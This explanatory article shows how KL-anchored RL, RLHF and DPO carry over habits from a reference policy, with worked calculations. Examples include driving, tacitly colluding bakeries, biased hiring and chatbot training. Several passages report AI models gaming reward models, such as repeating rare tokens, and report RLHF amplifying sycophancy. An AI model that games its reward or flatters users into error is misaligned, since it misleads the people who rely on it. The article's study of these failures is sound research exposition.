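# When AI agents anchored to existing behaviour inherit its bad norms

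## What does it mean to anchor an AI agent to existing behaviour?

Anchoring is a machine learning technique in which a developer trains an AI agent to earn reward but penalises it for drifting from an existing pattern of behaviour, such as recorded human driving, a market's past prices or an earlier model's answers. Developers of the leading chatbots have used it extensively. The penalty guards against mistakes in the reward, but it applies to any departure from the old behaviour, so it also discourages the agent from correcting whatever the original people or models were doing wrong.

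### The anchored objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. Anchored training adds a penalty, called the anchor, for departing from a second policy. This second policy, the reference policy, stays fixed or changes only slowly.

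The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference's. Then average those logarithms, weighting each action by how often the new policy takes it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

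Here π is the new policy and π_ref the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies score zero, and the number climbs steeply when the new policy often does something the reference rarely does. The training objective is then expected reward minus β times this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weight β is the anchor strength. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given distance from the reference. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula, so one can calculate how much of a habit survives training.

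Suppose the recorded drivers at a stop sign come to a full stop nine times in ten and otherwise roll through. An agent that rolls through half the time is 0.51 nats from them, and one that always rolls through is 2.30 nats away. With β at 0.1, always rolling through carries a penalty of 0.23 units of reward, so the time it saves must be worth at least that much. If nine in ten drivers rolled through instead, an agent that always stopped would get the same penalty, because the formula doesn't account for which behaviour is lawful.

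*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty becomes infinite for an action the reference never takes, so the trained agent will never take that action, however much reward it would earn. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so for them the penalty is large but finite. An anchor can therefore keep the agent from learning a good practice that the incumbents never adopted.

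The best-known use of the objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers fine-tune this model on example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to their choices. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out a version in which the gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the model against those scores while anchoring it to a frozen reference, usually the SFT model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, Lambert counts roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts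 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Recipes have since become far more elaborate, but the KL penalty was still the most popular way to restrain RLHF in 2026.

### Why developers accept the lost reward

Nobody has a formula for a good answer or good driving, so agents train on a stand-in. A reward model's score is at best correlated with what users want, and a strong optimiser finds cases where the two diverge. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk in the reward model gave them high scores. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy without the KL term that anchors it exploits such errors and ends with high scores and degenerate behaviour. How far the anchor prevents this is an empirical question.

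Even with a perfect reward, a language model would need some restraint. Korbak and colleagues show that a model that maximises only reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or share it among those that tie. They call this distribution collapse. In practice it appears as repetition and a loss of fluency and variety, and they list cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. The KL penalty prevents it by making the model's original distribution of answers part of the goal.

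Other agents have to work among people, who follow conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. Either side works if everyone picks the same one. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained twenty groups of ten simulated cars from scratch. Some groups settled on the left and others on the right, and a car trained in one kind of group did badly in the other. Adding a small imitation term to the training, a close relative of the KL anchor, fixed this with only twenty observations of the host group. Imitating those observations without any reward did not produce a competent driver.

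Similar results hold in Diplomacy, a much harder setting. In this seven-player strategy game, players need each other's support to win, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a KL penalty to tie an agent to a policy that imitates human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, it ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent that had learned only by playing itself, with no human data, ranked 32nd. The margins of error are wide, and the paper does not claim that its agent beats the best humans. When planning, the agent allowed for opponents who stuck fairly closely to human habits, with an anchor strength of up to 0.1, but after the opening turn it chose its own moves with a strength of 0.0001. So to fit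 in with people, an agent seems to need a good model of their conventions more than it needs to follow them strictly.

A developer can use any sensible reference if the only concern is flawed rewards or collapse. But if the agent needs to fit in, the reference has to come from the behaviour of the people it will meet, which includes their bad norms.

### Anchoring as a way to import ethics

Some researchers have also proposed using the anchor to make agents behave ethically. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that a reward usually specifies only the goal, so an agent sent to fetch a drug might rob the pharmacy. Writing a penalty for every such case is infeasible, so they propose ethics shaping, which compares the agent's behaviour with recorded human behaviour. The recordings can come from people pursuing quite different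 goals, and the method assumes that "under normal circumstances the majority of humans do behave ethically."

The method merges the recordings into one human policy and adds a term to the agent's reward. The size of the term is set by the KL divergence between the human policy and the agent's policy. The term is a penalty where the agent favours an action that people almost never take, and a bonus where it neglects an action that people nearly always take. Two thresholds define "almost never" and "nearly always", and the term is zero for actions that fall between them.

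In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Sixteen babies, five of them crying, also lie on the grid but do not affect its reward. With shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated humans did. In two driving tasks, shaped agents hit fewer injured cats and picked up more stranded elderly people, with little difference in collisions.

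The "humans" in these experiments were programs, which in the milk task wandered at random while obeying the rules about babies with 95% probability. The results show that the method can pass on the norms of a well-behaved population, but they do not test whether real populations behave well. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) doubt that they do in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*. They argue that people drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy, so somebody has to inspect the data. They add that norms change, so an agent trained on old data would need new data.

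If half of all drivers speed on some stretch of road, ethics shaping neither rewards nor penalises speeding there. If nearly all of them do, speeding crosses the upper threshold, counts as a positive ethical decision and earns a bonus. Wu and Lin try to keep the biases of any one pursuit small by collecting data from people with many different goals. This should work for vices peculiar to one pursuit, but people speed whatever their goal. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) raises another problem. Designers must tune the thresholds and penalties by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of the desired behaviour, and the method was meant to spare them that work.

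### Bad norms and who pays for them

The incumbents are the people, firms or earlier models whose behaviour supplies the reference. A bad norm is a practice, such as speeding, that is common among the incumbents and either harms others or breaks a standard they ought to meet. Its prevalence, p, is the probability that the reference policy shows it in a given situation.

Bad norms differ in whom they harm. Unsafe shortcuts endanger bystanders and the agent's own users, and a driving agent anchored to human drivers could inherit shortcuts like the rolling stop. Bias harms disfavoured groups. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Amazon's attempt to build a system to screen job applications, which the company halted in 2018 after finding that male-heavy data had skewed the system's predictions towards men.

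Tacit collusion harms customers by raising prices. Suppose two bakeries on one street sell similar loaves that cost £1 each to make. Each sells 100 loaves a day, minus 20 for every pound it charges and plus 10 for every pound its rival charges. If both charge £4, each sells 60 loaves and earns £180. This is the competitive price, or one-shot Nash price, because neither bakery can earn more by changing its price alone. If both charge £5.50, the monopoly price, each sells only 45 loaves but earns £202.50, which maximises their combined profit. Any price above £4 is supracompetitive.

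If the bakeries competed for only one day, the £5.50 price would not hold, because a bakery that cut its price to £4.40 would earn about £228 while its rival would earn £153. But they compete every day. If each expects a cut to send both prices back to £4 for good, then cutting gains about £25 once and loses £22.50 on every day that follows, so both keep the price at £5.50. They can do this without agreeing to it or even communicating. Keeping prices high through such expectations alone is called tacit collusion. The street's customers pay £1.50 more per loaf than they would at £4, and buy 90 loaves a day instead of 120. A pricing agent anchored to these bakeries' records starts out near £5.50, and its developer may not know why the bakeries charge that much.

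### Does common conduct show what is right?

Kim and colleagues call value alignment "mimetic" when a machine takes its values from what people do or say they prefer. They contrast this with "anchored" alignment, which ties machines to intrinsic values such as honesty and fairness. Their use of "anchored" is almost the reverse of the sense used so far. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, and so less honest than a machine anchored in their sense.

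They object that mimetic alignment derives an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. The fact that few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid, but that premise is hard to accept, since people regularly cheat a little and do not themselves want all the values they observe in others. A longer treatment, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), adds that some societies have generally practised and condoned slavery and racism.

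Developers can screen out bad conduct first, but Kim and colleagues argue that the ethics then comes from the principles of whoever did the screening, and that those principles need to be stated and defended. Their example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching considerate pedestrians, but might have learned to jostle people if it had watched a crowded New York street. The same point applies to ethics shaping, where programmers wrote the simulated humans' rules about babies.

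Asking people for judgements instead of copying their conduct does not avoid the problem either. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving model trained with RLHF that learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it. The human bias came in through the reward, so anchoring is only one of the ways an agent can inherit it.

The best defence of anchoring is that customs often hold knowledge that no designer wrote down. Some norms are hard to write down at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a norm implicit when a community has no standard way of putting it into words. Existing behaviour can also contain solutions that reward-driven training misses. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a game in which two agents could each gather plants for a small, safe reward or hunt a stag together for a large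 one. Agents that trained only with each other never settled on the joint hunt, but they often did when they also saw a moderate number of moves by established hunters.

Kim and colleagues grant part of this. In some countries drivers push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect it and make room. Whether pushing in is acceptable depends on this custom, so a machine has to know it. On their account, the machine uses the custom as evidence in a separate ethical test. A KL penalty includes no such test. It makes the custom the target and penalises the agent for departing from it, whether or not the custom would pass. The merging custom probably would pass, because the drivers who make room today push in tomorrow, whereas the bakeries' customers never get to set the price.

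## How much of a bad habit does an anchor pass on?

A KL penalty applies to good and bad habits alike. With this penalty, how much of a habit a fully trained agent keeps depends on how common the habit was among the incumbents, how much reward it gains or loses, and how strong the penalty is. This assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Real training often stops short of that policy and occasionally produces a very different one.

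### The best anchored policy

Take a single situation and move a sliver of probability from one action to another. If the objective rises, the policy was not yet the best one. At the optimum no such move helps, so every action must have the same marginal value. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that value by differentiating the objective:

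$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + 1\right)$$

Setting this to the same constant for every action and solving for π(a) gives the best anchored policy:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

To get π*, each action is given a weight equal to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over β, and the weights are divided by Z so that they sum to one. Raising an action's reward by β multiplies its weight by about 2.7. No other policy does as well as π*. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any policy π falls short of the best objective value by exactly β times the KL divergence from π to π*, which is zero only when the two are identical.

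Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits new evidence, and rescales the results. The reference is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the best policy is the original model's distribution of texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. A larger β gives the evidence less weight.

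The analogy fits poorly when the reference contains a bad norm. A prior is supposed to be a belief about what is true, but the formula gives a norm's popularity the same weight as such a belief.

### The odds rule

Now sort the actions in a situation into those that follow the bad norm, with total reference probability p, and the acceptable alternatives, with probability 1 − p. Suppose for the moment that all actions within a class earn the same reward, and write Δ for the reward gap, the reward for following the norm minus the reward for the alternative. Dividing one class's probability by the other's cancels Z and leaves a rule about odds, where p′ is the prevalence after training:

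$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result, in logarithms, for any two answers a model could give. Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the anchor strength. An agent that only imitates has an infinite β, so the bad habit's prevalence stays at p.

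Suppose four in five recorded drivers roll through a particular stop sign, so the odds of rolling through are 4 to 1. If a full stop earns β more reward than rolling through, the trained agent's odds fall to 4/2.72, or 1.47 to 1, and it still rolls through about 60% of the time. With a gap of 4β, it rolls through about 7% of the time, and the rate reaches 1% at a gap of about 6β. If rolling through earns β more instead, the agent does it about 92% of the time, more often than the drivers it learned from.

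| Δ/β | Norm at 5% before training | Norm at 80% | Norm at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 51% | 99% | 99.95% |
| +1 | 13% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 99% |
| −1 | 2% | 60% | 97% |
| −4 | 0.1% | 7% | 64% |
| −6 | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |

Even if an agent has only a 1% chance of rolling through each stop sign, and decides independently each time, it has a 63% chance of rolling through at least one of a hundred such stop signs.

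The size of Δ/β depends on the system. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts typical RLHF anchor strengths between 0.001 and 0.05. If a correct answer earns one point, a reward gap of −0.3 would reduce an 80% norm to 1% at β = 0.05, and a gap of −0.006 would do the same at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. At settings like these, the optimal policy keeps very little of a habit that the reward clearly penalises. The worrying habits are those that the reward encourages or treats almost neutrally.

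### When rewards vary within a class

Some rolling stops save more time than others, and a reward model scores some flattering answers higher than others. The odds rule survives, but the exponential of the gap gives way to a ratio of averages:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Each average covers one class of actions, weighted as in the reference. This follows from a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They point out that exponentials give most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few very high-scoring instances of a bad norm can outweigh its low average reward.

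For example, suppose acceptable answers always score 0, while bad answers score −0.2 95% of the time and +0.5 the other 5%, averaging −0.165. If bad answers start at 80% of the total, training with β at 1 reduces their share slightly, to 77%. Loosening the anchor by setting β to 0.1 raises their share to 97% instead, because training now gives much more weight to the rare bad answers that score high. A developer who checked only the average reward would not expect this increase.

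When rewards are small relative to β, the change in prevalence is roughly p(1 − p)Δ/β, so the average gap Δ does determine its direction. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for an 80% norm and about 0.01 for a 99% norm. Shapira and colleagues note that this factor protects a model whose answers are already nearly certain, because training can hardly amplify a habit the model almost never shows. For the same reason, training can hardly reduce a bad habit that the model almost always shows.

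### Rewards that penalise, ignore or favour the norm

When the reward penalises the norm, the norm becomes the less common choice only if the penalty exceeds β times the logarithm of the norm's original odds. That is 1.4β for an 80% norm and 4.6β for a 99% norm. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of threshold in a small simulation with two good answers, where the better one was rarer in the reference. They calculated that the trained policy would switch its preference to the better answer at a β of about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

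Often the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the norm. A coding agent may earn one point whenever its program passes the tests, even if the program follows an insecure practice common in the training examples. In Wu and Lin's milk task, the babies had no effect on the robot's basic reward. The gap in such cases is zero, so the odds don't change, whatever the anchor strength, and a developer can't reduce the bad norm by lowering β. Removing the anchor altogether is not a reliable fix either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the policy may then collapse onto a few of many comparably good outcomes, and one of those few could be the bad norm.

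Many harms to third parties probably belong here, since rewards usually specify only the goal.

If the reward favours the norm, the anchor only slows its spread. A norm that 5% of incumbents follow reaches 51% when the reward gap is three times β. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a documented case of the reward favouring a bad norm. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or objection, and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

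They then had a model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selecting the best of several responses reweights the reference in a similar way to anchored training, but the two are not the same, so this result supports the predicted direction of change and not the exact amounts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

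Whether the gap is positive or negative can depend on what the developer counts as reward. If the reward is one day's profit, a bakery in the two-bakery example does worse by keeping its price high than by cutting it. If the reward is profit over many days, keeping the price high does better, provided the rival answers a cut with a lasting one of its own. When several anchored agents share a market, each one's gap also depends on what the others have learned.

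### The cost of removing a norm entirely

The cheapest way to eliminate a norm is to set its probability to zero and scale up everything else in proportion. Korbak and colleagues describe this for a chatbot that must never curse: texts with curses get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities. Every remaining action becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely as before, so the divergence from the reference is

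$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = -\ln(1-p)$$

Eliminating a norm gives a KL divergence from the anchor of 0.05 nats for a 5% norm, 1.61 for an 80% norm and 4.61 for a 99% norm. Multiplying the divergence by β gives the penalty in units of reward. Eliminating an 80% norm is better than copying the incumbents only if the reward gap against the norm is more than about twice β. For a 99% norm, the gap must be nearly five times β. Even then, the best policy still follows the norm occasionally, because no finite reward gap reduces the odds of following it to zero.

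If the reference follows a norm with probability p, always following it incurs a KL penalty of −ln p, which is only 0.22 nats when p is 80%. An agent can therefore turn a common bad habit into a universal one for about a seventh of the penalty for dropping it. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a related failure in language models. The usual KL penalty discourages a model from doing things the reference rarely does, but not from abandoning things the reference does often. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts already in the reference, and lose other sound ways of reasoning, with little penalty.

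A reference whose actions barely vary in a given situation also causes problems in training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference's average action fixed and reduced the variation around it. As the variation approached zero, the KL terms exploded, training became unstable and the agent's returns fell.

### Why anchored policies depart from raters' preferences

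Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the closed-form solution to questions on which raters disagree in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Under the standard model of comparisons, if 40% of raters favour an option, its reward minus the alternative's is the logarithm of 40/60, or about −0.41. Suppose the reference picks that option 80% of the time and β is 1. The trained policy's odds of picking it are then 4 × 40/60, or 2.67, so it picks the option about 73% of the time, though most raters prefer the alternative.

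The mismatch comes from the reference, because the reward model in this calculation represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family does not remove the mismatch. With KL, the policy matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference is evenly split. If the reference is completely one-sided, the policy stays completely one-sided whatever the raters think. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

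Lowering β reduces the reference's influence but exaggerates the majority's. At β = 0.1, the same option falls to about 6%, although 40% of raters favour it. This is a problem in matters of taste, such as which dish a restaurant should add, because it disregards a large minority. But if the option is a bad norm, 6% is better than 40%, since the aim is not to match the raters.

Xiao and colleagues also examined two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled pairs of answers and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows. Thousands of different texts can also express the same norm, so an extreme ratio between two particular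 texts does not imply that a norm is nearly universal.

Their alternative method drops the reference penalty for ordinary text and rewards variety instead. It reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT. This fits their view that the anchor is a source of bias, but more than half of the mismatch remained on both models.

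### Does real training follow the rule?

The last part of the reduction in a bad norm barely improves the training objective. If the anchor follows the norm 80% of the time and the reward gap is −4β, the best policy still follows it about 7% of the time. An agent that stops improving at 12% falls short of the best objective value by only 0.017β, less than half a percent of the reward gap. With noisy rewards and a limited budget, a developer could easily miss the difference.

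Some popular algorithms also optimise something slightly different. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. It divides these scores by the spread of rewards in the group, which largely discards the size of the reward gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the effect of this when there are two possible answers, ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

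Under GRPO with groups of two, a penalised norm ends up at roughly β times its original prevalence. With a β of 0.04, the default in a widely used software library at the time, a norm falls from 80% to about 3%. With very large groups, it falls to about 0.1%. The size of the reward gap doesn't change these results. Under the ordinary odds rule, a gap of −0.01 at the same β would leave the norm at 76%, while a gap of −1 would almost eliminate it. But if the two rewards are equal, GRPO leaves the reference unchanged, as the ordinary rule does.

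Far more of the original behaviour remains in experiments on unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing particular information. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 3.8-billion-parameter model to forget facts about famous people. An answer earned one point if it contained no terms from a forbidden list. On question-answering tests about those people, the model's recall score fell only from 0.523 to 0.422.

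The paper explains this leakage floor with a theorem in which each update mixes in a small share of the original model, so some of its behaviour always returns. GRPO does not do this mixing, but the paper argues that the KL penalty, noisy rewards and small samples have a similar effect. The theorem gives only an upper limit on leakage, so it does not prove that a floor must exist. The paper's algorithm also resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, which should let the model move further from the original over time. A competing method with a much larger set of material to forget reached 0.257. Much of the knowledge did survive, but the experiment does not isolate the anchor as the cause.

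Che and colleagues found a case where the anchor fails to hold the agent at all. They trained models to answer factual questions, with a point for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for declining. If q is the probability that the model answers and v is the log-odds of answering, then the reward's effect on v and the anchor's pull back towards the reference both contain the factor q(1 − q). Both therefore approach zero as q does, so the anchor barely pulls on a model that has almost stopped answering.

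If the model could adjust v separately for each question, it would settle where the odds rule predicts. But questions share the model's parameters, so training on hard questions, where answering loses points, can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. In three runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. By the end of training, the anchor's pull was essentially zero.

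A single run on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they tested only one family of models, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. The habit lost in these runs was a useful one, so an anchor does not guarantee that a model keeps the reference's good habits.

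Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference's actions instead of the new policy's, would keep the model from abandoning answers completely, with a minimum answer rate roughly proportional to β. It would preserve bad norms in the same way. According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO's penalty in effect works in this reversed direction, which is why a share of a penalised norm remains however large the reward gap.

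Saturation also makes nearly universal norms slow to unlearn from the start. An agent that begins as a copy of a reference that follows the norm 99% of the time rarely tries the alternative and discovers that it earns more. If GRPO samples eight answers at a time, all eight will follow the norm in about 92% of groups. When all eight earn the same reward, the group provides no signal to change.

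## How is the reference policy chosen when language models are trained?

Developers rarely give much thought to which model should be the reference. They already have a fine-tuned model when they start reinforcement learning, so they freeze a copy of it and use that. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, complain that researchers study how to tie a model to its reference but seldom ask which model the reference should be. The choice matters because the reference determines how common each habit, good or bad, is at the start of training.

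| Reference | Whose behaviour it encodes | Why developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Writers of example answers, on top of the web's authors | It already exists and answers fluently |
| Raw pretrained model | Authors of web pages and other pretraining text | It needs no example answers |
| Distilled model | A larger model, minus some of its rarer behaviour | It is cheap to train and run |
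| Recent version of the model in training | The original incumbents, as modified by the reward so far | The model can keep improving under a strong anchor |
| None | Whoever shaped the starting model | It saves memory and computation |

### Web authors and paid demonstrators

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the standard reference. Developers have to run this reference model on every answer the new model produces in training, which can take a lot of compute at scale. Cha and Cho list InstructGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the systems that used this kind of reference.

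The usual reasons for anchoring to the SFT model concern competence. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a language model for research on catalysts, is trained with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its SFT version, so that its language doesn't get worse, its formats don't drift and its answers don't exploit the reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) give similar reasons in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. None of these is a reason to preserve the habits of the particular people whose writing was used to train the SFT model.

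Most of the model's behaviour comes from pretraining, and so from the people who wrote the web text it was trained on. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller set of example answers, which may come from paid writers or existing datasets. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that some developers instead fine-tune on the answers people preferred in the same comparisons that are used in the next stage.

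A reference policy can learn the approved behaviour from demonstrators and still give the old behaviour plenty of probability. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred answers, then checked how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Fine-tuning hardly raised that share. They don't find this surprising, since a model trained only on preferred answers gets no information about which answers are worse.

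Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF typically used a model pretrained on internet text as both the starting point and the KL reference. They called this "a convenient initialization – not a principled one", and warned that harmful biases in web text could persist through training. The base model can also influence the reward. If its confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model may learn to score confidence highly, and training then reinforces confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

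Many systems, including InstructGPT, used the SFT model as the reference instead, but the criticism applies to that model too, because it is the base model with some fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues nevertheless classed the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF. Researchers have since tried stronger references, several references at once, references that change during training, and no reference at all. Cha and Cho have proposed choosing a reference that covers the behaviour the developer wants. None of this work gives a reason to treat web text as a standard of conduct, so the 2023 judgement still seems right on that point.

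### How DPO builds the reference into its loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that does without a separate reward model. The developer takes pairs of answers that people have compared and trains the model on them directly. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(l)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

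Training changes only the first logarithm. The second is a constant for each pair, set by how strongly the reference favours one answer over the other. The loss falls whenever the model favours the preferred answer more than the reference did, even if the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

Chen and colleagues prove how far the loss on a pair must fall before the model ranks the two answers correctly. If the reference makes the rejected answer *k* times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall to −ln σ(β ln *k*). The model starts as a copy of the reference, so the loss on every pair starts at 0.693, whichever way the reference ranks the answers. If β is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.626 when the rejected answer is four times as likely, and to 0.490 when it is 99 times as likely. The probabilities of whole answers can differ by much more than this. If the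 natural logarithm of the rejected answer's probability is higher by 50, the loss must fall to 0.007.

The training signal also fades before the model learns to prefer the chosen answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the reference favours the rejected answer by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1. After some training, the model still favours the rejected answer, but by only 1 nat, or 2.7 to 1. The weight DPO puts on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, whereas a loss without a reference would give it a weight of 0.73.

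To see how often rankings flip in practice, Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three models, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, on an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time held-out loss was lowest. It mostly widened the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

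Training ended far from the optimum of the DPO objective, which explains most of what these models kept from their references. The optimum follows the same odds rule as RLHF, and with a small β and clear preferences it would overturn most of the reference's mistakes. For one published model, Zephyr-7B-DPO, Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly trained version would rank about 99% of pairs correctly, taking the median over a range of β. The actual model ranked 42% correctly. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, but after correcting for length the actual model still ranked only 54% correctly, compared with 98% for the perfectly trained version.

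These figures describe specific pairs of texts, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend them as a measure of a model's quality. A model could stop flattering its users by writing new answers that resemble neither text in a given pair, without reversing how it ranks the two. Still, a developer can't conclude from a steadily falling DPO loss that the model has unlearned the reference policy's errors.

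A better reference helps only somewhat. Yuan and colleagues compared three references built on Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT model, and a model that had already been through preference training. The preference-trained model made the fewest ranking errors, but it still favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. To address this, some methods ignore the offset whenever the reference is wrong.

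### Distilled references and the low-recall trap

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Many developers distil first, then do preference training with the small model as the reference. This order takes less compute, the final model has to be small anyway, and good distilled models are free to download. Cha and Cho argue that preference training should come first.

Distillation tends to preserve a model's common behaviours and lose its rare ones, so the small model has lower recall, covering less of the original's range. Suppose the small model is the reference and the developer wants one of the lost behaviours. Early in training, the new model is still close to the reference and hardly ever produces the behaviour, so there is little to reward. When it does produce it, the KL penalty is very large. Cha and Cho call this combination the low-recall trap. A version of it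 also occurs in DPO, where the offset shrinks the updates for pairs whose preferred answer the reference has almost lost.

The first test used points on a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, arranged in a three-by-three grid with the centre missing. One cluster was the target, and the reward was highest at its centre. Both pipelines started from a six-cluster model fitted to this distribution. One distilled it into a model with three or four clusters, then aligned the smaller model to the target. The other aligned the six-cluster model first, then distilled it to the same size.

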